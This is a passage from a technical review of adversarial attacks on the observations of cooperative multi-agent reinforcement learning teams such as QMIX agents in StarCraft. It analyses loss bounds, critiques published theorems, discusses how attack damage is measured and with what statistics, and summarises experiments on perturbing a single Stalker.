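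The average is over games as they unfold under attack. No term exceeds $2L\epsilon$, and the discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, the discount weights sum to 100 over an endless battle. If the attacker flips a decision worth 0.11 at every step, the loss is 11. If it does so at a random tenth of the steps, the loss is about 1.1. Over a battle of 60 steps, the weights sum to about 45, and the loss from flipping such a decision at every step is about 5.

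The lemma is an equality, so it also gives a lower bound on the loss. If the agent always takes the action with the highest true Q-value, every term is zero or positive, and no combination of changed actions can raise the return. If an attacker changes decisions worth at least 0.5 at a random tenth of the steps, and doesn't help the agent at the others, the loss in a long game is at least 5. Such an argument could prove an attack harmful, but it requires the true margins at the steps where the attack succeeds.

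The Q-values in the lemma assume clean play after the current step. If the victim's policy is recurrent, however, an attack can corrupt its memory and cause more wrong actions after the attacker stops, each of which loses further value. An attacker who is active at a tenth of the steps may therefore change more than a tenth of the actions.

### Close decisions flip first

To flip a decision, the attacker has to remove the entire clean margin, which is also the value lost by the flip. The easiest decisions to flip are therefore those where a flip loses the least value. An untargeted attack accepts any replacement action, so at small budgets it mostly causes flips that lose little value.

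Suppose that an agent's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that the attacker's budget is large enough to overcome any margin up to 0.2. The attack flips 10% of the decisions, and each flip loses 0.1 of value on average. The loss is 0.01 per step, or 1 over a long game at γ = 0.99. If the budget doubles, so that the attacker can overcome margins up to 0.4, the attack flips 20% of the decisions and each flip loses 0.2 on average. The total loss rises to 4, so twice as many flips cause four times the loss. Real margins won't be spread so evenly, but the number of flipped actions is likely to be a poor guide to the damage, especially at small budgets.

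In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) study attacks on the messages that agents send one another, which the receiving agent takes in as part of its observation. They distinguish an attack's success, meaning that the victim's action changes, from its impact on the team's performance. They object to untargeted attacks because a reinforcement learning problem often has many valid solutions, and an agent that knows several loses little when an attacker pushes it from one to another.

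Suppose a robot has to reach the opposite corner of an empty grid, where every route made only of right and up moves has the same length. An attacker could change the robot's action at nearly every step, swapping right for up and up for right, and the robot would still arrive on time. In terms of the lemma, the margins are zero, so any number of these flips does not reduce the value. Near-ties are probably common in more complex tasks too, because an action lasts for one time step and the agent can often correct a poor one at the next.

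The objection seems right for attacks that accept any change of action. But the grid robot can also move left or down, which wastes a step and then another to undo it, so an attacker who can make it do that has a real effect.

Actions that lose more value are harder to induce. Lin and colleagues found that their search for a perturbation sometimes failed when the target action's Q-value was too far below that of the clean action. They therefore train the attacker to choose harmful targets but penalise it for the square of that gap. Standen and colleagues propose a loss that raises the probability of every alternative action, with more weight on those further below the best. With both methods, the attacker flips more actions but does somewhat less harm with each flip.

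An attack that rarely succeeds can still do more harm than one that succeeds reliably. Suppose a Marine loses 0.2 in value by stepping back and 6 by walking into enemy fire. An attack that makes it walk into enemy fire once in 30 attempts does as much harm as one that makes it step back every time.

There is also some evidence against the assumption of accurate values. Standen and colleagues assume that agents are well trained and have correct Q-values, but some of the teams they attacked did better than the same teams without an attack. With exact values, this could happen only by chance. They conclude that their assumption doesn't hold. It presumably doesn't hold for many other trained teams either. Where estimates are poor, the agent is most likely to have been wrong in close decisions, which are also the ones an untargeted attack flips most easily.

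### Why step-by-step attacks are short-sighted

Forcing the agent to take the action with the lowest Q-value at every step does not produce the most harmful attack. An action's Q-value is the expected return if the agent acts without interference afterward, but the attacker intends to keep interfering.

Suppose an attacker can make a Marine either waste a shot, which loses the team 0.5 in value, or step into the open, which loses only 0.1 because a Marine that plays well afterwards will step straight back. Once the Marine is in the open, though, the attacker can flip its next decision too and keep it there, which loses 3 at that step. At γ = 0.99, the second plan loses 0.1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.07 in total. An attacker who uses the critic to choose one step at a time will pick the wasted shot and do about a sixth of the damage.

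Zhang and colleagues give the exact form of the attacker's problem. For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest possible attack, $\tilde{V}$, satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of false states the attacker may present. The attacker chooses the perturbation that minimises the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state *under continued attack*. This has the same structure as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with perturbations as the attacker's actions and the victim's losses as its rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution.

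PGD on a critic uses the clean value $V(s')$ in place of $\tilde{V}(s')$. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and MAD include no future value. Even if PGD found the best perturbation for its loss at every step, it would still be solving a different problem from minimizing the value under attack, $\tilde{V}$.

A game like SMAC has far too many states to solve the equation exactly, but an attacker can learn an approximate solution. Lin and colleagues train a separate agent to choose the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward, with the other agents fixed, and then use gradient methods to induce those actions. This attacker can plan ahead, but it assumes that the victim will take every action it chooses. The penalty on the gap in Q-values only partly corrects for this.

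Guo, Liu and Zhou, in the paper that introduced SAJA, offer a theorem that would limit how far a one-step attack can fall short. If the critic's error never exceeds $\epsilon_Q$, they claim, the attack comes within

$$\frac{2\epsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best possible one. With a perfect critic, the shortfall would be zero. The Marine in the open is a counterexample, since the critic there is exact and the one-step attack still falls short by 2.57.

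The error is in the step of the proof that replaces the value under attack with the clean value. These values differ by the damage the attack does. Guo, Liu and Zhou include a term for this difference but drop it "for simplicity" as a higher-order error, although it is as large as the quantity of interest. Keeping the term adds at least γ/(1−γ) times the attack's largest damage to the bound, or about 5.7 times that damage at their discount factor of 0.85. The proof also evaluates the critic at the perturbed state and the game at the true state, without accounting for the difference. The theorem therefore doesn't show that their attack comes close to the worst case, though the attack may still work well.

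### Bounds from the distance between policies

The $2L\epsilon$ bound applies to an agent that always takes its highest-valued action. For stochastic policies, the published bounds are based on how much the action probabilities change. The usual measure is the total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

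Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss under the strongest attack, from the worst starting state, is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot \max_{s}\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, at any single step. The theorem needs no critic and no assumption that the agent plays well. If no allowed perturbation changes the action probabilities much, then no attack can do much harm, even one that plans ahead.

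At γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. The return lies between −100 and 100 times $R_{\max}$, so no attack on any policy can reduce the return by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if no perturbation, in any state, changes the action probabilities by more than about 1%. For a deterministic policy, it is uninformative if any perturbation changes the action in any state, because the distance is then 1.

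The performance-difference lemma shows why the bound is loose. At each step, the expected loss is at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. If this gap never exceeds 6 and the distance never exceeds 0.01, the total loss at γ = 0.99 is at most 6. Zhang and colleagues' constant is about as large as it would be if a single action could change the outcome of the rest of the game from the best possible to the worst. That can happen, but most actions in most games matter much less.

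They use the theorem mainly to justify a training method that penalises changes in the action distribution under perturbation. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still uses the same quantity, the largest total variation distance within the budget, to analyse robustness.

A small distance does not guarantee good play. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward when an attacker can disguise one state as another. A policy that acts at random earns some reward, and the attack doesn't affect it because it ignores its observations. How much value an agent can lose therefore depends partly on how much it relies on its observations. They also use the environment to prove that a stochastic policy can do better under attack than any deterministic one, and that sometimes no policy is best from every starting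 state.

Guo, Liu and Zhou extend the bound to teams. Their second theorem limits the team's loss to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2n}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{\tilde{s}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces total variation because it is easier to compute, and a standard inequality converts one to the other. Unfortunately, their own agents are deterministic, so the divergence, and with it the bound, becomes infinite as soon as the attack has any effect.

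They nevertheless take the theorem as support for attacks that maximise the action difference, calling this "a principled objective". But the theorem only gives an upper bound on the loss, so it guarantees that a small action difference causes a small loss, not that a large difference causes a large one. In the grid robot example, an attacker can change the robot's action at nearly every step, making the action difference as large as possible, without causing any loss. Such bounds are useful to a defender who wants a guarantee, but an attacker who wants to know whether MAD will hurt a particular team has to test it.

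### What changes with a team

In a team trained with QMIX, the victim's own Q-values rank its actions but are not in units of team reward, so they don't directly give the loss from a flip. QMIX trains only the team's value, $Q_{tot}$, to match the reward. The individual values are inputs to the mixing network and have no target of their own. Doubling one agent's values and halving the weights that the mixing network applies to them would change neither $Q_{tot}$ nor the agent's behavior.

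A small change in the victim's value changes the team's value by about that amount times $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_a$, a factor that depends on the state. If the factor is 0.2 at one moment and 3 at another, a margin of 0.11 corresponds to 0.022 of team reward at the first and 0.33 at the second. The $2L\epsilon$ derivation still holds for the individual values, but an attacker who compares margins across agents or time steps without multiplying by this factor may pick the wrong victim or the wrong moment. Even the converted margins are unreliable, because the mixing network estimates the value of bad actions poorly.

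With two or more victims, a joint error can cause a much larger loss than the separate errors combined, as with the two Marines holding a narrow passage. It can also cause a smaller one, and an attack on two agents can even do less damage than an attack on one. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and have both learned to keep left. If an attacker makes one of them keep right, they collide, but if it makes both keep right, they pass each other safely.

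Zhu and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the number of victims, $m$. It concerns the safety cost, but the reasoning would be the same for reward. They make two assumptions. The first is that a perturbation within ε changes any agent's action distribution by a total variation distance of at most $L_\pi\epsilon$. The second is that changing one agent's action, whatever the others are doing, changes the critic's value by at most $B$. The whole team's action distribution then changes by at most $mL_\pi\epsilon$, and changing all the victims' actions changes the critic's value by at most $mB$. They multiply the two, with a factor of 2 from the definition of total variation, and get

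$$2m^2 L_\pi \epsilon B$$

for a single attacked step. From this they suggest that attacking more agents may raise the cost more than enlarging the perturbation would.

The square comes from the method of proof, and the same assumptions give a bound that grows only in proportion to $m$. We can replace the victims' clean action distributions with the attacked ones, one victim at a time. Each replacement changes one agent's distribution by at most $L_\pi\epsilon$, and so changes the expected cost by at most $L_\pi\epsilon B$. After $m$ replacements, the expected cost has changed by at most $mL_\pi\epsilon B$. For three victims, this bound is $3L_\pi\epsilon B$, compared with $18L_\pi\epsilon B$ in the published bound. The argument also holds for joint errors like the one in the narrow passage, because $B$ already has to cover the case where the other Marine has stepped back.

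For an attack that never stops, Zhu and colleagues' main bound has an extra term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$, to allow for the attacked team drifting into unfamiliar states. This term is also unnecessary, because their analysis of a $K$-step attack uses the performance-difference lemma, which already averages over the states the attacked team visits. Letting $K$ grow without limit in that analysis gives a bound without the term.

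The first assumption excludes many teams. A QMIX agent always takes its highest-valued action, so when its top two actions have nearly equal values, an arbitrarily small perturbation can change its action distribution completely, and no finite $L_\pi$ exists. Even where the assumptions hold, the result is only an upper bound. Zhu and colleagues also give a lower bound for a single step, which permits a decrease in the safety cost as large as the increase permitted by the upper bound. Over a whole episode, their lower bound is zero.

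Teammates can also make up for a victim's mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is at its safety limit and the unattacked agents' actions can affect the cost, some small change in those actions cancels a small cost increase caused by the victims. They also show that agents re-solving their safety problem would make this change. Trained agents with fixed networks may not respond that way, and they can react only to what they observe, usually a step later. Any compensation they provide is already included in the victim's true Q-values, which are defined for teammates that keep playing as trained. If a Marine steps back and another reliably fills the gap, the true cost of stepping back is small, and an accurate critic would show a small margin.

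## How the damage is measured

The bounds in the previous section are mostly too loose to predict how much an attack will harm a particular team, so researchers run games with and without the attack and compare the results, but they don't agree on which results to compare. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a review of security in deep reinforcement learning, described the measures then in use as "generally ad hoc", and that still seems fair.

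### Changed actions and lost value

The share of actions that an attack changes is the easiest measure to compute, because a tester can get it from recorded observations without running a game. It doesn't measure how much harm each change does, so it can be close to 100% for a harmless attack like the one on the grid robot.

The share of actions changed by an attack also depends on which steps are counted. If a Marine dies halfway through a 60-step battle, and the attack changed 15 of its actions before that, the share is 25% of all steps but 50% of the steps at which the Marine had a choice. If a stochastic policy fires with probability 0.6 and retreats with probability 0.4, two draws from it will differ 48% of the time even without an attack. With continuous actions, nearly every perturbation changes the output a little, so the tester has to measure how far the action moved. Li and colleagues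 count a low share in an attack's favour, because they use the consistency of the victim's actions as a measure of stealth.

The value lost per changed action is more informative, but it requires accurate Q-values. A tester without a good critic can estimate it by restoring the simulator to the moment of the change, forcing either the clean action or the wrong one, and letting the unattacked team finish the game. This works well for serious mistakes. If returns vary between playouts with a standard deviation of 3, measuring a gap of 6 with a standard error of 1 requires 18 playouts per action, while measuring a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 requires 7,200. The method also misses harm done through the victim's memory, unless the playouts start with the corrupted memory.

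### Reward, wins and casualties

Team reward reflects every effect an attack has on play, including how teammates compensate for it. On SMAC, however, it can make a lost battle look like a moderate setback, because a losing team still earns points for the damage it deals. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both reward and win rate for a battle between two teams of eight Marines. Under one attack, the reward fell 27%, from 20 to 14.56, while the win rate fell from 100% to 32%.

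The win rate is closer to what a user of the team would care about, but it is coarse. A battle won with one survivor counts the same as one won with five, so a team that usually wins easily can become much weaker before its win rate falls. Once the rate reaches zero, a stronger attack can't lower it further.

Guo and colleagues report the mean number of dead on each side alongside reward and win rate, which helps to explain defeats that look the same by win rate alone. In their battle of eleven Marines against eleven, a QMIX team trained on poisoned rewards lost every game with only about two of its own dead and no enemies killed, because the agents ran away until time was up. Under the observation attack, a normally trained team also lost every game, but nearly all its Marines died and it killed about half the enemies.

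*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) argues that researchers often overlook episode length. If a team of robots still finishes its task but takes twice as long, it uses more energy, and the reward may barely reflect this. Length is harder to interpret in a battle, since a short episode may be a quick win or a quick defeat.

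Safety cost needs to be measured separately from reward, because Zhu and colleagues found that attacks could raise the cost while the reward held steady or even rose. With three of six agents attacked, one team's mean cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while its reward stayed slightly above the clean level, so a tester who looked only at reward would have found no damage. The share of episodes over the safety limit is also worth reporting, because a mean cost of 10 may come from a cost of 10 in every episode or a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten.

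Zhu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the mean reward under attack is no lower than the mean reward without it. This test is strict when the means are noisy, because an attack with no effect on reward would fail it about half the time.

### Why percentage drops mislead

A percentage drop in reward makes sense only if zero reward has a clear meaning, such as nothing achieved, and in many tasks it doesn't. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) gives the mean returns of random and expert teams on three small tasks in which discs move around a plane. In one of them, Spread, the agents try to cover a set of landmarks and lose points for their distance from the landmarks, so even an expert team's return is negative.

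Suppose that an attack on an expert team costs it exactly half its advantage over a random team in each task:

| Task | Random | Expert | Under attack | Percentage drop | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | −0.57 | 36.12 | 17.78 | 51% | 50% |
| Spread | −79.14 | −28.46 | −53.80 | 89% | 50% |
| Adversary | −13.26 | −1.75 | −7.51 | 329% | 50% |

The percentages differ only because each scale has a different zero point. If Spread gave every team a bonus of 100 points per episode, the drop would be 35% instead of 89%, even if the agents played exactly the same way.

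The last column comes from placing the result between the clean policy and a random one:

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where $J$ is the mean return. A bonus added to every return cancels out, and so does a change of units. $D$ is 0 if the attack does nothing and 1 if the victims do no better than random agents, and it can exceed 1. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same two reference points for its training curves. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) measures damage in this way too, but with a fixed minimum score for each game in place of the random policy's score.

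Dividing by a single reference score doesn't solve the problem. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gives the example of the Atari game Freeway, where a random agent scores close to 0, so dividing by its score turns ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing attacks and defences, averages the return over several values of ε and divides by the clean return, counting values above 1 as an improvement. On Spread, where returns are negative, a fall from −28.46 to −53.80 would give 1.89 and so count as an improvement.

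The random policy is not always a sensible floor, though. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) is a suite of tests in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners. In one cooking task, the random agent did better than every other agent because it stayed out of its partners' way, so $D$ would be meaningless there. In another task, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked good by comparison, and serious damage would look small. It seems best to report the raw returns next to $D$. If the attacker perturbs only one agent in a team, the natural reference is the same team with only that agent acting at random.

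### Competitive games

In a competitive game, as with SMAC's scripted enemies, the damage depends on how well the opponent exploits mistakes. Tests are repeatable with either a scripted opponent or a frozen one, whose policy is fixed after training. However, a frozen opponent may have learned to exploit only the mistakes made by the agents it trained against.

An opponent that is still learning is a more demanding test, but it may gain by getting better at the game rather than by exploiting the attack. To check, the tester can train another copy of the opponent for just as long against the unattacked victim and compare the two opponents.

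In a zero-sum game, reporting one side's return is enough, because one side's loss is the other's gain. But in a mixed game both sides may lose, as when an attacked car brakes for no reason and holds up the car behind it, so the tester should report each side's return.

A difference between clean and attacked results can come from which side the victim starts on or how draws are counted, rather than from the attack. If a victim wins 60% of its games when it moves first and 40% when it moves second, it needs to move first in the same share of clean and attacked games. If a victim wins 50 and loses 50 of its 100 clean games, then wins 30, draws 40 and loses 30 under attack, its win rate falls by 20 points, but its score stays the same if a draw counts as half a win.

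A rating against a pool of opponents avoids some of these problems. In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above its opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

An attack that lowers a victim's rating by 100 points reduces the victim's expected score from 50% to 36% against an equal opponent, but only from 99% to about 98% against a very weak one. A win rate against a weak opponent can therefore hide a substantial loss of strength.

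A single rating rests on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. This can fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats the superhuman Go program KataGo but loses to human amateurs. It uses only legal moves and does not alter KataGo's observations. Results against each member of the pool are therefore worth reporting separately.

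Wang and colleagues kept the victim fixed and measured both their opponent's win rate and the computing time needed to train it. Without the second measure, training a stronger Go player for longer than KataGo would count as an attack. They also note that such an opponent gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent would gain over the result of perfect play. The damage from an observation attack is likewise a lower bound on what the worst perturbations within the budget could do.

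### What to compare an attack with

Suppose an attack on one agent lowers the team's reward from 18 to 14. If random sign noise of the same size lowers it to 15, only one of the four lost points comes from following the gradient. The team is still fragile, but an attacker could do most of the damage without access to its weights.

Guo, Liu and Zhou use sign noise as a control. Uniform and normal noise are weaker controls because PGD might beat them simply by pushing most features to the edge of the budget. In a weighted sum of many features, uniform noise between −ε and ε typically has about 58% of the effect of sign noise, and normal noise with a standard deviation of ε, clipped at ±ε, has about 72%. Andam and colleagues note that most earlier work used only uniform and normal noise. They add sign noise, a skewed distribution, and noise that drifts slowly over time, and report whichever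 did the most harm at each ε. Slow drift is useful because an agent with a memory may average out noise that changes at every step.

Because PGD tries several perturbations of each observation, a fairer control draws one random sign pattern for every PGD step across all restarts, scores each pattern with the attack's loss, and keeps the best.

A random-action control shows how much the team depends on the victim. In the version Lee and colleagues use, there is a 30% chance at each step that one randomly chosen agent takes a random legal action. The control is most useful when it matches the attack's rate, so if PGD changes 20% of the victim's actions, the tester replaces a random 20% of them with random legal ones. This may well do more harm than PGD, because PGD most easily flips close decisions, while random replacement is just as likely to change clear ones.

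Controlling the victim's actions directly gives an estimate of the most damage that an attack on its observations could do. False observations do harm only through those actions, so the best direct controller of the same agents can do at least as much harm. If direct control lowers the reward only from 18 to 17, a weak PGD result shows that the victim matters little. If direct control lowers it to 4, the same PGD result suggests that the victim resists this particular attack. Guo and colleagues train a direct controller, or "traitor", by reversing the team's reward. However, a trained traitor may do much less harm than the best possible one, and the estimate applies only to attacks on that one agent.

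The last comparison is with a stronger attack at the same ε. Lee and colleagues include a network trained by reinforcement learning to output harmful perturbations. Unlike PGD, this network can plan ahead. If such an attacker does twice the damage, the PGD result greatly understates how vulnerable the team is.

### Checking that the search worked

A small drop in reward can mean either that the attack is weak or that the victim is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) offers a checklist to help researchers distinguish the two. It is meant for testing defences, mainly of image classifiers, and warns against following the checklist mechanically. Most of the checks carry over to agents if the tester applies them to the attack's loss on a fixed set of recorded observations. The return is a poor substitute because it is noisy and can rise or fall when the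 attack's search improves.

The simplest check is to double the number of steps. If the loss still rises noticeably, the search had not finished. PGD should also reach a higher loss than FGSM. Zhu and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 steps for most parts of their attack and found only moderate changes, though they compared costs and rewards rather than the loss.

The attack needs to be run with several step sizes, because too large a step makes the search jump back and forth, as in the worked example of the Marine, and too small a step leaves it short of the edge of the budget. Andam and colleagues use 10 steps of ε/10. Starting from the clean observation, a feature reaches the edge only if all 10 steps move it in the same direction, and a single step back leaves it at 0.8ε. The loss may be highest there, and a run with larger steps would settle whether it is.

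Restarts test whether the search gets stuck. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have been effective in earlier work. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) ran PGD from five random starts against teams of four agents crossing a grid. It reported the lowest of the five success rates, which was 3 to 8 points below the rate from a single start. But the lowest of five noisy results is partly low by chance. If each start's 30 episodes amount to 120 independent trials, one per agent, and the agents' true success rate is 75% under all five attacks, the lowest measured rate would be about 5 points below that on average. An attacker can get the benefit of restarts without this bias by comparing the losses from all the starts at every time step and applying the best perturbation.

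Random search is a control and also a check on how well PGD optimises. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying 10,000 or more random perturbations per input. If any of them succeeds where PGD failed, PGD can be improved. The check is especially useful for defended networks, whose gradients can be misleadingly weak.

The last check is to repeat the attack at several values of ε. Every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the maximum loss cannot fall as ε grows. If the measured loss does fall, the search has missed a perturbation with higher loss. The damage to the team may fall even when the search is perfect, because the loss is only a proxy for damage. Zhu and colleagues found that their attacks on one team were strongest at an ε of around 0.06 and weaker at some larger values. Plotting the loss as well would show whether the search or the choice of loss was responsible.

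The sweep should extend to budgets that no real attacker would have. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker set them all to 0.5, so the victim always receives the same observation. PGD at that budget should do at least about as much damage as this constant input. If it does less, something is wrong with the search or the loss.

### What belongs to the budget

The same ε can be a large change to one feature and a trivial one to another. If a robot's observations contain raw physical quantities, an ε of 0.05 shifts a joint angle in radians by about 3 degrees, which might matter a good deal, but shifts a speed that ranges from −10 to 10 by only 0.25% of its range. Pattanaik and colleagues rescale the observations to lie between 0 and 1 before setting the size of the attack, and SMAC does something similar. Even after rescaling, a feature might vary by only 0.02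 in normal play, and a shift of 0.05 would take it well outside the values the victim has encountered. Setting each feature's limit in proportion to its standard deviation in clean play would make the attack more even across features.

The size of a perturbation also depends on the number of features. Changing every feature by 0.05 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.49 for a SMAC agent with 96 features and 8.4 for an Atari agent with 28,224 pixel values. An ε of 0.05 on SMAC is therefore not comparable with an ε of 0.05 on Atari, and neither is comparable with a limit of 0.05 on the Euclidean length.

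For a team, the attack budget also includes how many agents the attacker reaches and how often. In a 60-step battle, attacking all five Marines at every step alters 300 observations if nobody dies. Lee and colleagues' FGSM attack, which picks one random agent per step, would alter 60, and attacking one fixed Marine at a quarter of the steps would alter 15. A table that lists only ε would not show these differences.

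The timing of the altered steps matters as well as their number. In their survey, Standen and colleagues describe attacks by their magnitude, tempo and location, and cite work on single agents in which well-timed attacks needed far fewer altered steps. Attacking a random tenth of the steps is much less effective than attacking the decisive tenth, so papers should also report how the steps were chosen.

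### Sampling error

Suppose an attacked team wins 3 of 32 games, the number of games Guo and colleagues play per setting. The win rate is 9.4%. The textbook 95% interval,

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

runs from about −1% to 19%, which can't be right, because the formula works poorly for small counts. The Wilson interval, which is designed for such cases, runs from about 3% to 24%. A team that wins none of its 32 games could still have a true win rate of up to about 11%, so these results don't establish that one team is more robust than the other. With 400 games and a win rate near 10%, the margin would be about 3 points either way.

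For returns, the standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Take two attacks, each tested on 2,500 episodes, whose returns have a standard deviation of 90. Each mean has a standard error of 90/50 = 1.8, and their difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5.$$

Even after 5,000 episodes, chance could easily produce a difference of 3 between the attacks, but is unlikely to produce a difference of 8. Starting both attacks from the same initial states reduces the standard error of this difference if their returns are positively correlated. A correlation of 0.75 lowers it to about 1.3.

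The choice of average can also hide damage. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean of 50 episodes, which discards the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. This protects the result from outliers, but the outliers may be the episodes in which the attack worked. If a team that always scores 20 scores 0 in a fifth of its attacked games, the ordinary mean falls to 16 and the interquartile mean stays at 20.

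Running more episodes reduces uncertainty only about the team being tested. Two teams trained by the same algorithm from different random seeds can differ in how vulnerable they are. If the damage varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10, five runs give a standard error of about 4.5 for the algorithm's average, however many episodes each team plays. Showing that QMIX is more vulnerable than MAPPO therefore requires testing several independently trained teams of each.

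## Experiments on cooperative teams with discrete actions

All the StarCraft experiments below include the map 2s3z, where two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range, face an identical team controlled by the game's script. Under gradient attacks, QMIX teams on this map have won between 0% and 65% of their games. Much of this spread seems to depend on the number of agents attacked and the choice of which wrong action to induce, and little on the number of gradient steps.

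### One Stalker

In 2020, Lin and colleagues attacked a single Stalker, the same one throughout. Before perturbing any observations, they took direct control of it to see how much harm it could do, and played 500 games with each rule for choosing its actions:

| Rule for the Stalker's action | Mean reward | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random available action | 11.10 | 3.4% |
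| Lowest team value in the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest Q-value in its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned, to minimise team reward | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned, with a penalty on targets that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

This team almost never wins without a working Stalker, so even a simple attack can defeat it by keeping the Stalker from contributing. The two rules based on the lowest value should nearly always pick the same action, because QMIX's estimate of the team's value never rises when one agent's value falls. Their results differ by about two games in 500, presumably by chance.

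Lin and colleagues then let the Stalker's policy choose its actions but perturbed its observations. With one-step, untargeted FGSM, the team still won 28.7% of its games, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random. They call both figures team rewards, but 3.4% is a win rate in their results, and 28.7% must be one too, because as a share of the maximum reward it would be only 5.7 points, far below the 9.35 the team earned under the most harmful direct control.

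They explain the weak result by saying that changing an action doesn't necessarily reduce the reward, which fits the argument that untargeted attacks mostly flip close decisions. The comparison doesn't prove this, though, because the random rule replaced all of the Stalker's actions, while FGSM may have changed only some of them. A control that replaced actions at random, at the same rate as FGSM, would show whether FGSM changed too few actions or whether its changes did too little harm.

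Each step of their iterated attack raises the Q-value of a chosen target action. With the lowest-rated action as the target, the team's win rate fell to 7.33% and its reward to 11.63. This is a large improvement on untargeted FGSM, but it comes from changing both the number of steps and the goal at once. The perturbations were also large for features that range from −1 to 1. They added up to 20.37 on average over 96 features, or 0.21 per feature, so ε must have been at least 0.21.

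Even so, the attack did less harm than random actions. The learned target was more harmful than the lowest-rated action when the attacker controlled actions directly, but using it made the iterated attack less effective because the attack induced its target actions less often.

### Gradients that point the same way

Lin and colleagues found that the Q-values of different actions have similar slopes, which makes the Stalker hard to steer toward a target action. The slopes were largest for the Stalker's own health, but raising that feature raises the other actions' Q-values as well as the target action's Q-value.

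Their solution is to change two features at a time. For each pair of features, they add up the slopes of the target action's Q-value to get $T$, and the slopes of all the other actions' Q-values to get $O$. The pair's score is

$$S = \begin{cases} -T \cdot O & \text{if } T \text{ and } O \text{ have opposite signs,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The attacker moves the highest-scoring pair of features in the direction that raises the target, then recomputes the scores and repeats. Suppose one feature has a slope of 0.5 for the target and 1.6 for the other actions together, and a second has slopes of 0.1 and −1.9. Raising only the first feature increases both the target and the total for the other actions. Raising both features gives $T = 0.6$ and $O = -0.3$, so the target increases while the total for the other actions decreases.

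The rule is stricter than necessary. A pair that raises the target action's Q-value by 3 and every other action's by 0.1 gets a score of zero, although it would close the gap quickly. A cross-entropy loss that pulls towards the target would use that pair. Some of the iterated attack's difficulty may therefore come from its loss, which contains only the target's Q-value, and not from having so few features.

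The pairwise attack, adapted from an image attack called JSMA, worked very well when it could take large steps. Lin and colleagues played 100 games with each setting. With a fixed step of 0.9, the team won no games under any target rule. With a step of 0.1, the team won 2% of games when the target was the lowest-rated action, but 83% when the learned policy chose the target. The learned policy's targets, which were the most harmful under direct control, were thus by far the worst choice for an attacker limited to small steps. It isn't clear why the lowest-rated action was so much easier to exploit, since its Q-value is by definition the lowest.

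Their best version of the attack starts with a small step and increases it until the attack succeeds. Combined with the learned targets and the penalty, it cut the reward by 10.62, almost the same as the 10.65 from direct control. The win rate fell to 0%, from a clean rate given as 98.9% in the abstract and 99.8% in the results. The perturbations added up to 8.33 on average, less than half the iterated attack's total. A budget of 0.05 per feature would allow a total of at most 4.8 across the 96 features, so the fall to 0% is little evidence of what attackers with small budgets could do.

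Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks on only the continuous features and noticed no major difference, so false categories, such as a wrong unit type, were not responsible for the result.

In replays, when the Stalker took the lowest-rated action, it walked out of the enemy's sight and hid while its team lost. Under the learned policy, it hid until its team was nearly dead, then walked towards the enemy and usually died as well. Sometimes it drew teammates away with it.

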